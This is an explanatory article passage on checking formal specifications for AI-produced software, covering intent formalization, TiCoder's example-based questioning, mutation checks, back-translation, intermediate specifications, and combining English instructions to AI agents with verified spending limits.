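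Another option Dalrymple and colleagues discuss is to forbid advice that the AI system itself "believes" to be harmful. This avoids having to define harm from the outside, but a verifier would need a reliable way to read a system's beliefs, which is difficult for a neural network. (The claim that a complete specification of harm is mathematically impossible is a separate matter, and its proof is circular.)

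Formal specification has done best with properties that resemble memory safety. Type checkers enforce simple rules in every program, and a verified compiler has one main requirement, that each translated program behaves like its original. The properties can also involve the physical world. Engineers routinely specify that a drone must stay within a safe region, because position and speed are easy to define and measure. A rule for a whole system can also be easier to write than a rule for one of its parts. For example, "the car doesn't hit anyone" is fairly clear, but it is hard to define in terms of pixels what makes an image show a pedestrian.

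### Ways to catch specification errors

If AI systems take over most proof work, people will mainly have to check specifications. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann calls it "genuinely hard" to get the specification and assumptions right for a real system.

Lahiri calls the translation of a user's informal intent into checkable specifications "intent formalization". It differs from ordinary autoformalization because the user's request is usually incomplete, so a faithful translation isn't enough. The specifications can be as simple as a few tests, which help where a request is ambiguous. More detailed specifications set conditions on a program's output. Language models wrote such conditions for large Java projects, and these caught one in eight of several hundred real bugs. At the other extreme, one system translated the written standards for 20 network formats into formal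 descriptions, from which a tool generated provably correct programs for reading the data.

A simple way to check a specification is to try to prove something that should follow from it. For example, a correct specification of sorting should imply that the output is as long as the input. A specification that requires only ascending order doesn't imply this, because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The method works only for consequences that somebody thinks of, but it's often easier to think of a consequence than of the missing condition.

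Users can also look at examples. TiCoder, a system Lahiri worked on, generates several programs from one request, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. Answering no rules out every program that keeps repeats. In one study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it.

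The capture-the-flag players who had to draw their own examples improved much less, if at all. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but software that looks for disagreements between candidate programs probably finds better examples than people trying to confirm a first impression. If all the candidates share a misunderstanding, however, TiCoder won't detect it.

Another method is to introduce mistakes deliberately and see whether the specification rejects them. Lahiri's specification for removing every number that occurs more than once should accept [1, 3, 4] for the input [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. Here are five altered outputs:

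| Altered output | Rejected? |
|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | Yes, because 2 occurs twice in the input |
| [1, 3] | Yes, because 4 is missing |
| [1, 3, 4, 5] | Yes, because 5 isn't in the input |
| [4, 3, 1] | No |
| [1, 1, 3, 4] | No |

The specification catches three of the five, a score of 60%. The result [4, 3, 1] may be fine if the user doesn't care about order, so someone has to judge each case that gets through. The score also depends on whether the altered outputs resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make. In Lahiri's evaluation, automatic checks like this found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two that contradicted themselves because of copying errors. Developers can alter the program instead of its output, as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronFleet's check for repeated requests.

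Translating a specification back into ordinary language lets people compare it with the original request. The translator shouldn't see the request, since the translation could then just repeat it. A careful translation of `red → eventually(blue)` is "if red is on at the start, blue is on then or later", which makes the missing "always" obvious. A looser translation, "if red is on, blue comes on", sounds like the intended rule and hides the error. Even an accurate translation may not be enough, since the capture-the-flag players did no better with English text than with formulas.

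Comparing independently written specifications, as the AI agents did in the CLEVER audit, also exposes errors, except those that both authors make.

Finally, developers can reduce the number of specifications that people have to check. Suppose a system has two parts, A and B, and an intermediate specification M describes what A passes to B. The developers prove that A always meets M, and that B produces the right final result whenever its input meets M. The first proof fails if M requires more than A delivers, and the second fails if M requires too little for B to work with. If both proofs succeed, the final result is right even if M isn't what anybody meant, so people have to check only the specification of the final result and the assumptions about the system's surroundings.

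This protects only the property in the final statement. For a secure connection, that statement might be that every message arrives unchanged. If both computers had used Philipp's SSH component with its two swapped values, they would presumably have computed the same wrong keys, and every message would still have arrived unchanged. The error mattered because other people's software follows the standard, which the final statement doesn't refer to.

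### What ordinary-language instructions offer

Developers already give AI systems many of their instructions in ordinary language. The main advantage is that a sensible reader fills in what the words leave out, as with Smith's refrigerator contract. A language model can similarly apply "be careful with customers' money" to cases nobody listed. The people affected by an instruction can also read and object to it without learning a formal language.

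The disadvantage is that nobody can prove a system will follow such an instruction. Another model, or the same model after an update, may interpret the same words differently. People who want a particular interpretation can also look for wording that produces it.

Developers can combine instructions in English with formally specified limits. A shop might tell an AI agent in English to give refunds when customers have a good reason, and put verified software between the agent and the bank that allows at most £100 per refund and 50 refunds a day. The agent can't give away more than £5,000 a day through this software, however badly it misreads its instructions. It may still pay £100 to a fraudster, and it can't repay a customer who is owed £150.
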